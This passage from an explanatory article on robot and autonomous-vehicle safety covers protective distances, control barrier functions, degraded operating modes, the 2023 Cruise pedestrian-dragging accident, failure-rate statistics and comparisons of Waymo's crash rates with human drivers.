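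| The arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margins | 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Protective distance | | 1.30 |

The monitor therefore triggers a stop when the measured distance falls to 1.30 metres. The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this distance. Each tenth of a second cut from the reaction time shortens the distance by 0.26 metres. Halving the arm's speed, with the same braking force, lets it stop in 0.15 seconds and reduces the trigger distance to about 0.85 metres.

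The calculation depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.3 metres, the person is only 1.0 metre away when the monitor triggers the stop. The arm will still be moving at about 0.3 metres per second when they collide.

Stopping the arm for every passer-by wastes time, so many systems slow it first. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. As a person crosses the warning field, the arm's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge to zero at the edge of the protective field. With those edges at 2.3 and 1.3 metres, the arm would move at half speed when a person is at 1.8 metres.

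The protective distance can also change with the arm's movement. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a stop zone made of spheres around the parts of its arm. Software recalculates the spheres' size every 0.1 seconds, so they grow when the arm speeds up and shrink when it slows down. Production took 11% longer than it did without safety interventions, a smaller increase than with a conventional method that adjusts speed by distance alone. ISO 10218 now includes the protective-distance formulas in a binding annex. They were previously in a separate technical specification.

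### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is another way to limit the controller's commands. It is a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of danger. For an arm that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, *h* could be the distance between them minus 0.5. The monitor then accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* is changing and *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If *α* is 2 per second and the person is 1.5 metres away, *h* is 1.0 and the gap may shrink by up to 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it may shrink by only 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not shrink at all.

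If the controller's command breaks the condition, the monitor replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. This usually disturbs the task less than a full stop. The arm may have to retreat. For example, if the person is 0.6 metres away and approaching at 0.3 metres per second, the arm has to back off at 0.1 metres per second or more. If a wall is behind the arm, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

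The mathematics guarantees that a robot which starts safe stays safe, provided that the monitor knows the true state, the model of the robot is accurate and the motors can do what the condition demands. The guarantee no longer holds if the state estimate is wrong. If the robot overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, it will calculate that *h* is zero when the person is 0.3 metres away. It can then satisfy the condition while 0.2 metres inside the forbidden zone. Designers can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance, but an error in perception, such as failing to detect the person at all, has no useful upper limit.

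A real arm can't change speed instantly either. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for this by basing *h* on the smallest distance predicted while the arm reacts and brakes. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration towards or away from the arm stays constant during that time. People move more jerkily than that, so the margin *C* has to cover the difference. If somebody trips and falls towards the arm, the guarantee holds only if that margin is large enough.

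### An experiment with a faulty controller

Woodman and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot, which had to collect parts from a table and sort them. While the robot stood at the table, a rule blocked it from driving forward. At 72 seconds, the researchers made the controller request forward movement. The monitor blocked the request, and the robot did not hit the table.

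The researchers expected this result, since the rule always applies when the robot detects a table. The experiment shows that the monitor can override a faulty controller, but a single blocked request is very little evidence of how reliably it would do so. The test also relied on the table sensor working.

The researchers tested sensor faults separately, using a simulated ultrasonic sensor that measures the distance to an obstacle. The software takes several readings and calculates a confidence level from how much they vary. When the researchers injected two false readings, the confidence level fell below the required 0.7. When they made the sensor fail completely, the software returned a special value to indicate the failure.

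According to the paper's description, the robot should stop if an obstacle is closer than 200 millimetres or if confidence is below 0.7. However, the rule printed beside it stops the robot only if the obstacle is close and confidence is at least 0.7, so the robot could still drive forward with a dead sensor. This may be a printing mistake rather than a fault in the tested software, but it shows that even a four-line safety rule needs checking.

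The confidence calculation would also give the highest possible confidence to a sensor stuck at 2 metres, because confidence rises when readings agree. To detect this fault, the monitor would need a second sensor or one of the tests for stuck sensors described earlier.

The paper also reports an average delay of 218 milliseconds between a person appearing in front of the robot and the monitor restricting its motors. At its limit of 0.15 metres per second, the PeopleBot would travel only 33 millimetres in that time, but the arm and the walking person in the earlier example would get 0.57 metres closer to each other. A protective distance has to allow for the slowest response, so it should not be based on the average.

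### When stopping is dangerous

Woodman and colleagues designed their monitor on the assumption that stopping is the safest response to any error. That suits a slow wheeled robot, which stays upright without power. It also suits many industrial arms, because electricity holds their brakes open and the brakes close when the power goes off.

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Stopping it by cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Likewise, a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load, and a patient-lifting robot that stops halfway may leave someone unable to stand or sit.

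Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so it can hold its position. In a safety-rated monitored stop, an arm stays powered while a safety circuit checks that it doesn't move.

A controlled stop takes longer, which increases the protective distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies this problem for a humanoid working behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The required distance between the curtain and the danger is

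*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is a person's assumed speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking, and *T* is the total time needed to stop. *C* depends on the size of the smallest object that the curtain can detect. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, *C* is 0.128 metres. If the humanoid took one second to stop safely, the curtain would have to be about 1.73 metres away.

*T* is hard to determine because a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The researchers could only use the longest time they measured, and stopping from an unusual stride could take longer. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while the person approaches from the other side, so they restricted its route and speed. They present the resulting distance as a bounded estimate and do not claim certification for the complete robot. *Safety Engineering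 for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that, more broadly, safety standards are adapting more slowly than humanoids are advancing.

### Carrying on with reduced abilities

A safe state is a condition that the robot can enter and hold with an acceptably low risk of harm. Sometimes the robot can reach it most safely by continuing to operate in a limited way. A warehouse vehicle with a faulty lidar might use its other sensors to drive slowly to a repair bay, because stopping immediately could block a fire exit.

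Crestani and colleagues describe two ways for a robot to continue after a fault. It can switch to another method for the same action, such as following a wall when it can no longer determine its position accurately, or it can make a new plan. Replanning is more flexible but can take too long when something is about to go wrong. If neither works, the usual response is to shut the robot down in a safe state, though Crestani and colleagues suggest asking a remote operator for help.

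The right response also depends on where people are. Gleirscher and Calinescu studied a factory cell in which an operator shares a workbench with a robot arm and a spot welder. The original safety system made an emergency stop if someone approached the welder or reached into the bench while the machines were active. The researchers proposed more specific responses:

| Situation | Response | Normal operation resumes when |
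| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator enters the protected area while the robot or welder is active | The welder switches off and the robot adjusts its speed to the operator's distance | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
| The robot brings a part to the bench while the operator is there | The robot limits its force | The operator has left the bench |
| The operator and robot are using the bench at the same time | The robot makes a monitored stop | The operator has left the bench |
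| The operator is close to the active welding spot | The welder switches off and the robot makes a monitored stop | The operator has left and someone has completed a reset |

The last column matters as much as the response itself. In the forklift death in Washington State, the vehicle had stopped safely and became dangerous when it restarted by itself. A rule requiring someone to confirm the area was clear before it restarted would have given the worker a chance to get out from under the forks.

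Gleirscher and Calinescu use software to generate the controller from a model of the cell, including the chance of sensor and human errors. The software checks possible controllers against the safety requirements and selects one that also performs well on measures such as productivity. This can prevent mistakes in the controller's logic, but the proof that the controller meets the requirements applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a second operator if the model leaves one out.

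Driverless cars have a similar range of responses. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, defined five degraded states:

| State | Condition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A minor malfunction | Continue until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that reduces driving performance | Pull over somewhere safe |
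| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The last three responses aim for what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because the term only means a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Stopping in a lane can lead to a collision from behind, while pulling over requires the car to move again, which is safe only if it perceives its surroundings correctly.

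### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

One of Cruise's cars had incorrect information about its surroundings when it pulled over in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and submitted a redacted version of the findings to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

A pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no one on board. She landed about 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

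About 0.05 seconds later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour before its final stop.

The car's software chose its response to a collision partly based on where the impact occurred, which it determined from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered her as being beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but its response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane.

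The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. This error about the car's location combined with the error about the woman's location to set the car moving.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident. By the definitions used here, however, the map label was a fault, and the lidar's blind area and the method of locating the impact were functional insufficiencies. Koopman also treats the accident as evidence that designers have to look beyond implementation defects.

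There was other evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. It had also tracked a pedestrian in the next lane until shortly after the Nissan hit her. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

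A monitor for a different problem finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the rotation of one rear wheel stopped matching that of the others. The software registered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The software happened to respond correctly despite a wrong diagnosis, as it never detected that a person was causing the slip.

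Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, almost exactly when she landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman takes the same figure to mean that an immediate response would have prevented the collision. This disagreement has no bearing on the dragging, which happened after the car had stopped.

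Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving system and describes a software update that would have kept the car still in this accident. Koopman proposes a broader precaution, under which the car would at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared. Cruise's operators connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then.

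Waiting for permission is risky, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. On a city street, those risks seem much smaller than the risk of moving a car that may have someone underneath it, though this could be different on a motorway. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) observes that the published investigation gives no reason for the pull-over strategy beyond reaching a minimal risk condition, so it is unclear how carefully Cruise had compared the risks of staying put and pulling over.

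### Planning for a failure that nobody prevents

All the responses described so far begin when the robot detects a problem. If a gripper suddenly lets go of a bottle of hot water, the robot has no time to respond, and the harm depends largely on whether the bottle is above a table or someone's lap. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) propose choosing movements that would do little damage if the robot failed along the way.

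Their planner would look for the sequence of robot states *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>T</sub>* that minimises

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [ *V*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) + *w* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *e<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>j</sub>* | *F*) · *S*(*e<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>j</sub>*) ]

*V* is the penalty for moving from one state to the next, such as the length of the movement. Each *r<sub>j</sub>* is a possible source of harm, which can be the robot's body, the object it carries or the contents of that object. Each *e<sub>i</sub>* is a person or thing nearby. *P<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that *r<sub>j</sub>* harms *e<sub>i</sub>* if a failure *F* occurs at that moment, and *S* is the severity of that harm. The weight *w* sets the priority of safety relative to efficiency.

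The formula leaves out the probability of the failure itself, because the researchers assume that some failures are inevitable and undetectable. This is convenient because that probability is hard to estimate, but it also means the planner can't favor movements that make a failure less likely, such as carrying a heavy object more slowly.

Researchers built FailBench on the physics simulator MuJoCo to study what happens after failures. It lists 19 kinds of failure, including loose joints, drifting sensors and weak grips, but does not yet support them all. The software changes properties such as motor strength or joint friction during a movement, then records what the robot touches and with how much force. One failure, the complete shutdown of a joint, represents both a broken motor driver and an emergency stop. In one example, a simulated arm loses power in its shoulder and falls onto the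 table.

The paper's experiment is much narrower than the simulator. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on another one, and the only failure was dropping the object. The researchers used the formula to score and compare four paths made by an ordinary planner, not to create paths. They gave some objects on the table a severity of 10 and others 2. They estimated the probability of a hit from how much the carried object overlapped with each object below it when viewed from above.

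They then simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment in each run.

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total cost with *w* = 1 | Average safety cost in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly ranked path 4 as the safest and path 2 as the most dangerous, but it put paths 1 and 3 in the wrong order. In simulation, the cost of path 1 was about eight times that of path 3. The formula also greatly underestimated the differences between paths. It predicted that the cost of path 2 would be less than twice that of path 4, but in simulation it was about 21 times as high.

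One possible reason is that the overlap calculation treats the object as if it fell straight down. An object dropped by a moving arm keeps moving sideways, and it can bounce or roll after it lands. Chance may also have contributed, because a 25% failure rate gives only about 15 drops per path. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric model is too simple for realistic predictions. They also assume that the robot knows what every object is and how easily that object would be harmed, which is rarely true in a home.

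The choice of path also depends on *w*. With *w* set to 1, path 2 has the lowest total cost, so a planner using the formula would have chosen the path that did the most damage in simulation. With any weight between about 1.2 and 4.7, it would have chosen path 3, which is only slightly longer and far safer. With a higher weight, it would have chosen path 4, which requires 44% more motion than path 3 for a small further gain in safety.

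## How is the chance of a dangerous failure calculated and tested?

The formula in *Failing Gracefully* leaves out the probability that a part will fail. For hardware, engineers can estimate that probability from records of many identical parts, and safety standards set limits on it. The probability is harder to estimate for software because software failures depend on the situations in which it runs. For driverless cars, much of the evidence comes from counting crashes over a known distance.

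### Failure rates

The failure rate *λ* is the expected number of failures per hour for each working unit. If 1,000 robot brakes run for 1,000 hours each and ten of them fail, *λ* is about 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/*λ*, which is 100,000 hours here.

If the rate is constant, the probability that a brake works for *t* hours without failing is

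*R*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

The exponential comes from dividing the time into short steps of length Δ and multiplying together the brake's probabilities of surviving each step, 1 − *λ*Δ. After a year of continuous use (8,760 hours), *R* is about 92%. After 100,000 hours, the MTBF, it is 37%, so most brakes fail before then.

A constant rate means that an old brake is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. That is often a fair approximation for electronics in the middle of their life. But manufacturing defects cause extra failures early on, and bearings, cables and brake linings wear out. The test of 1,000 brakes gave an MTBF of more than 11 years, but it lasted only six weeks, so it provides no evidence about wear after ten years. Designers therefore set a fixed schedule for replacing parts that wear out.

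The earlier figure for the underwater vehicle Sentry, one affected dive for every 28 hours, counts a dive with several failure events only once. The formula can also correct for this. If events occur at a constant rate and each dive lasts about 12 hours, the 57% of dives with no event imply one event about every 21.5 hours.

### Dangerous failures and diagnostic coverage

A dangerous failure in a circuit that stops a robot when someone comes near leaves the robot unable to stop when it should, while a safe failure stops it unnecessarily. Automatic checks detect some dangerous failures, and the rest go undetected until somebody tests the circuit or needs it to work.

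With invented rates, the failures of one stop circuit might divide as follows:

| Type of failure | Rate per hour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 10 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | The robot stops for no reason |
| Dangerous, detected | 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | A self-test finds the failure and stops the robot |
| Dangerous, undetected | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | The robot keeps moving when a person approaches |

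Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by rate, that automatic checks detect. Here it is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. Because of the weighting, a self-test could detect nine of ten kinds of dangerous failure and still have low coverage if the tenth kind makes up most dangerous failures. The test also has to detect the failure before someone needs the circuit, so a self-test that runs once a day gives little protection to a person who walks up an hour after the failure.

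### Two circuits with a shared cause

Suppose the designers add a second, identical stop circuit, so that either one can stop the robot. Each circuit has a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> undetected dangerous failures per hour. Technicians test both once a year and repair whatever has failed.

If the circuits fail independently, each has a probability of about 0.0088 (10<sup>−6</sup> × 8,760) of failing during the year. The probability that both fail is 0.0088<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives about 9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> double failures per hour, more than 100 times lower than the failure rate of a single circuit.

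Now suppose that 5% of each circuit's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as water in a shared cabinet. These common-cause failures occur at 0.05 × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, more than five times the rate of independent double failures. Adding the second circuit then makes a dangerous failure only about 17 times less likely than with one circuit.

The shared cause also determines which improvements are worth making:

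| Design | Independent double failures per hour | Common-cause failures per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | 0.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Tested monthly | 0.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Each circuit half as likely to fail | 0.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
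| Shared causes reduced to 1% | 0.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |

Monthly tests barely change the total, though they shorten the time the robot runs without protection after a failure. Putting the circuits in separate cabinets could help much more. The 5% is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because failures of both circuits at once are too rare for most companies to count.

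### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades each safety function by its rate of dangerous failure:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- |
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
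| e | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Designers choose the level a function needs by asking how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be serious and people are often nearby, the function needs level d if they can usually avoid the danger and level e if they can't.

The level a design reaches under the standard depends on its failure rate, the structure of the circuit, its diagnostic coverage and the measures against common-cause failures. Designers score those measures with a checklist. A single-channel design can't reach level e, however reliable its parts are.

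The level applies to the complete function, from the sensor to the brakes. The pair of circuits above has a rate in the band for level e, but if the sensor added 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour and the brakes added 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, the total would be about 4.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which is level d.

The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 required safety functions to meet performance level d, with a structure in which no single fault disables the function, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sets more explicit requirements for individual safety functions, with lower requirements for a class of small, slow and weak robots. For most industrial robots, functions that protect people, such as the emergency stop, still generally need level d.

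At the upper limit of level d, a function fails dangerously once every million hours, or 114 years of continuous use. A fleet of 10,000 robots running 4,000 hours a year would have about 40 such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if a person is in danger before the function is repaired.

### Why software has no comparable rate

A brake can fail under the same conditions in which it worked the day before, but a software bug causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. The robot described earlier that kept accelerating when its speed reading became "not a number" might never receive that value in one building and receive it daily in another, so its failure rate depends partly on the building. The standards therefore mainly regulate how developers specify, write and test safety software instead of assigning it a value of *λ*.

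Identical copies of a program share the same bugs, so designers might instead have separate teams write different versions. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

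Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams have no contact. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. But if 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Two different programs can still be safer than one, but multiplying their failure rates exaggerates the benefit.

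The same difficulty is worse for a learned policy because nobody can list the inputs on which it fails, retraining can change which inputs those are, and policies trained on similar data may fail on the same ones.

### How long a test has to last

Another approach is to run the complete robot and count failures. If its true failure rate is *λ*, the probability of no failures in *t* hours is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *λ*, testers need a failure-free test so long that a robot with rate *λ* would pass it only 5% of the time:

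*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20) ÷ *λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

For a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour, that is three million hours, or about four months of continuous running for 1,000 robots.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this rule to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The required distance depends on the US death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the distance would be about 214 million miles.

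The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22% for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The growth of robotaxi services has made it more practical to drive such distances. When Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo was providing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone by September 2026.

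### Software updates and earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. An update can remove one dangerous behaviour and introduce another, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles restarts with each new version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, and Waymo reported 271.3 million six months later. At roughly four million miles a week, one version of the software would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles.

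Throwing away all the earlier evidence seems too strict, because most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. Bayesian methods let testers use that evidence. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then adjust those probabilities based on the test results.

For example, suppose simulation and design reviews justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and leave a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. The car then drives 92 million miles without a death, a distance over which human drivers would average one. The probability of this is *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 90%, if the car is the safer kind, and *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 14%, if it is the more dangerous kind. The probability that the car is the dangerous kind therefore falls from 10% to 1.6%. With no prior evidence, 92 million miles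 would be only a third of the distance needed.

The reliability of the conclusion depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the reviews had justified 50% confidence instead of 90%, the same drive would leave a 13% chance that the car was the dangerous kind.

Testers can also count an earlier version's miles at a reduced weight. If the old version covered 200 million miles without a death and they give those miles half weight, the new version needs another 175 million to reach 275 million. At one-tenth weight, it needs 255 million. The right weight depends on what the update changed, and no formula gives it. The old miles should count for more after a change of map format than after the planner is retrained, but engineers could disagree about most changes between those two.

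### Importance sampling

Simulation can produce more miles, but most simulated miles are uneventful too. Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a scene *x* in the real world and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. After *n* simulated runs, the estimated probability of a crash is

*P* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *C*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) · *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

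where *C* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone steps in front of a warehouse vehicle on 1 trip in 10,000, and the vehicle hits them in 1 of 50 such cases. The probability of a collision is then 2 in a million per trip. To see 100 collisions, testers would have to simulate about 50 million ordinary trips. If they make someone step out on half of all trips, 10,000 trips are enough. Each collision is then weighted by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated probability is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, which is again 2 in a million.

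A good *q* is hard to find for driverless cars, because a crash can depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a program to control the surrounding traffic. Most moments of driving contain no danger and are of no use for training, so they trained the program only on the critical ones. The program let the traffic behave normally most of the time and chose when to make another vehicle do something dangerous. They also tested a physical car on test tracks, feeding simulated traffic to its software. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

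Such a speed-up reduces the simulated miles needed but does not make the simulator more accurate. If people in the real warehouse step out ten times as often as *p* assumes, the estimate will be ten times too low. The estimate also omits any type of crash that *q* never produces.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo (2026) published its latest comparison with human drivers on 24 September. It covers 271.3 million miles in five areas up to June 2026, all without a human driver in the car. The data page from Waymo gives these rates:

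| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and include crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For the any-injury rate, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers.

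These differences are too large to be due to chance. For example, Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. It is harder to tell whether the benchmark is right, but an independent study makes it possible to check.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. They work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed minor crashes from the automated cars' records rather than adding unreported human crashes to the benchmark. To decide which crashes to remove, they read each company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. With those crashes removed, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68%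 lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two benchmarks for human drivers are close in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the IIHS rate for Phoenix is 1.96 per million miles, against Waymo's benchmark of 1.95, and the figures for Los Angeles are 2.54 and 2.49. In San Francisco they are 1.87 and 6.71, probably because IIHS averaged over a wide urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but about 59% of the injury crashes it estimates its cars avoided are in San Francisco. Using the IIHS figure there would reduce the overall difference in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%, which is still large.

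The IIHS result depends on descriptions written by the companies. Teoh and colleagues suggest that their count of reportable crashes was more likely too high than too low, because the police were not involved in all of them. But the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. Their percentages imply that about 180 crashes involved the police, compared with the 159 they counted as reportable. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would reduce the difference only from 68% to 64%.

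Company descriptions can also obscure which vehicle hit the other. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read the descriptions of crashes involving any company's automated vehicles. Damage records showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang therefore used the damage records to examine the more severe rear-end crashes. In those, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. The finding that driverless vehicles rarely run into the vehicle ahead therefore doesn't depend on the companies' wording.

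### Criticisms of the comparison

Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody on board in 31 of 64 driverless crashes, and Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with people on board, and 66% of human crashes. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash, though this comparison doesn't measure how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag rate fell by as much as the injury rate, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall difference.

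The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car isn't "safe" just because it crashes less often than humans do, since people can drive much better than they do on average. The benchmark includes older cars too. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent human-driven models as well as with all cars. Injury claims were 90% lower than for the recent models and 92% lower than for all cars, so newer safety equipment explains very little of the difference.

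Fatal crashes are too rare for the data so far to show whether Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because it counts vehicles rather than deaths and leaves out freeways.) Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo could have at most one fatal crash for the data to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that it will take a billion miles. He also notes that most of the data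 come from places with fairly good driving conditions, such as Phoenix and the Bay Area.

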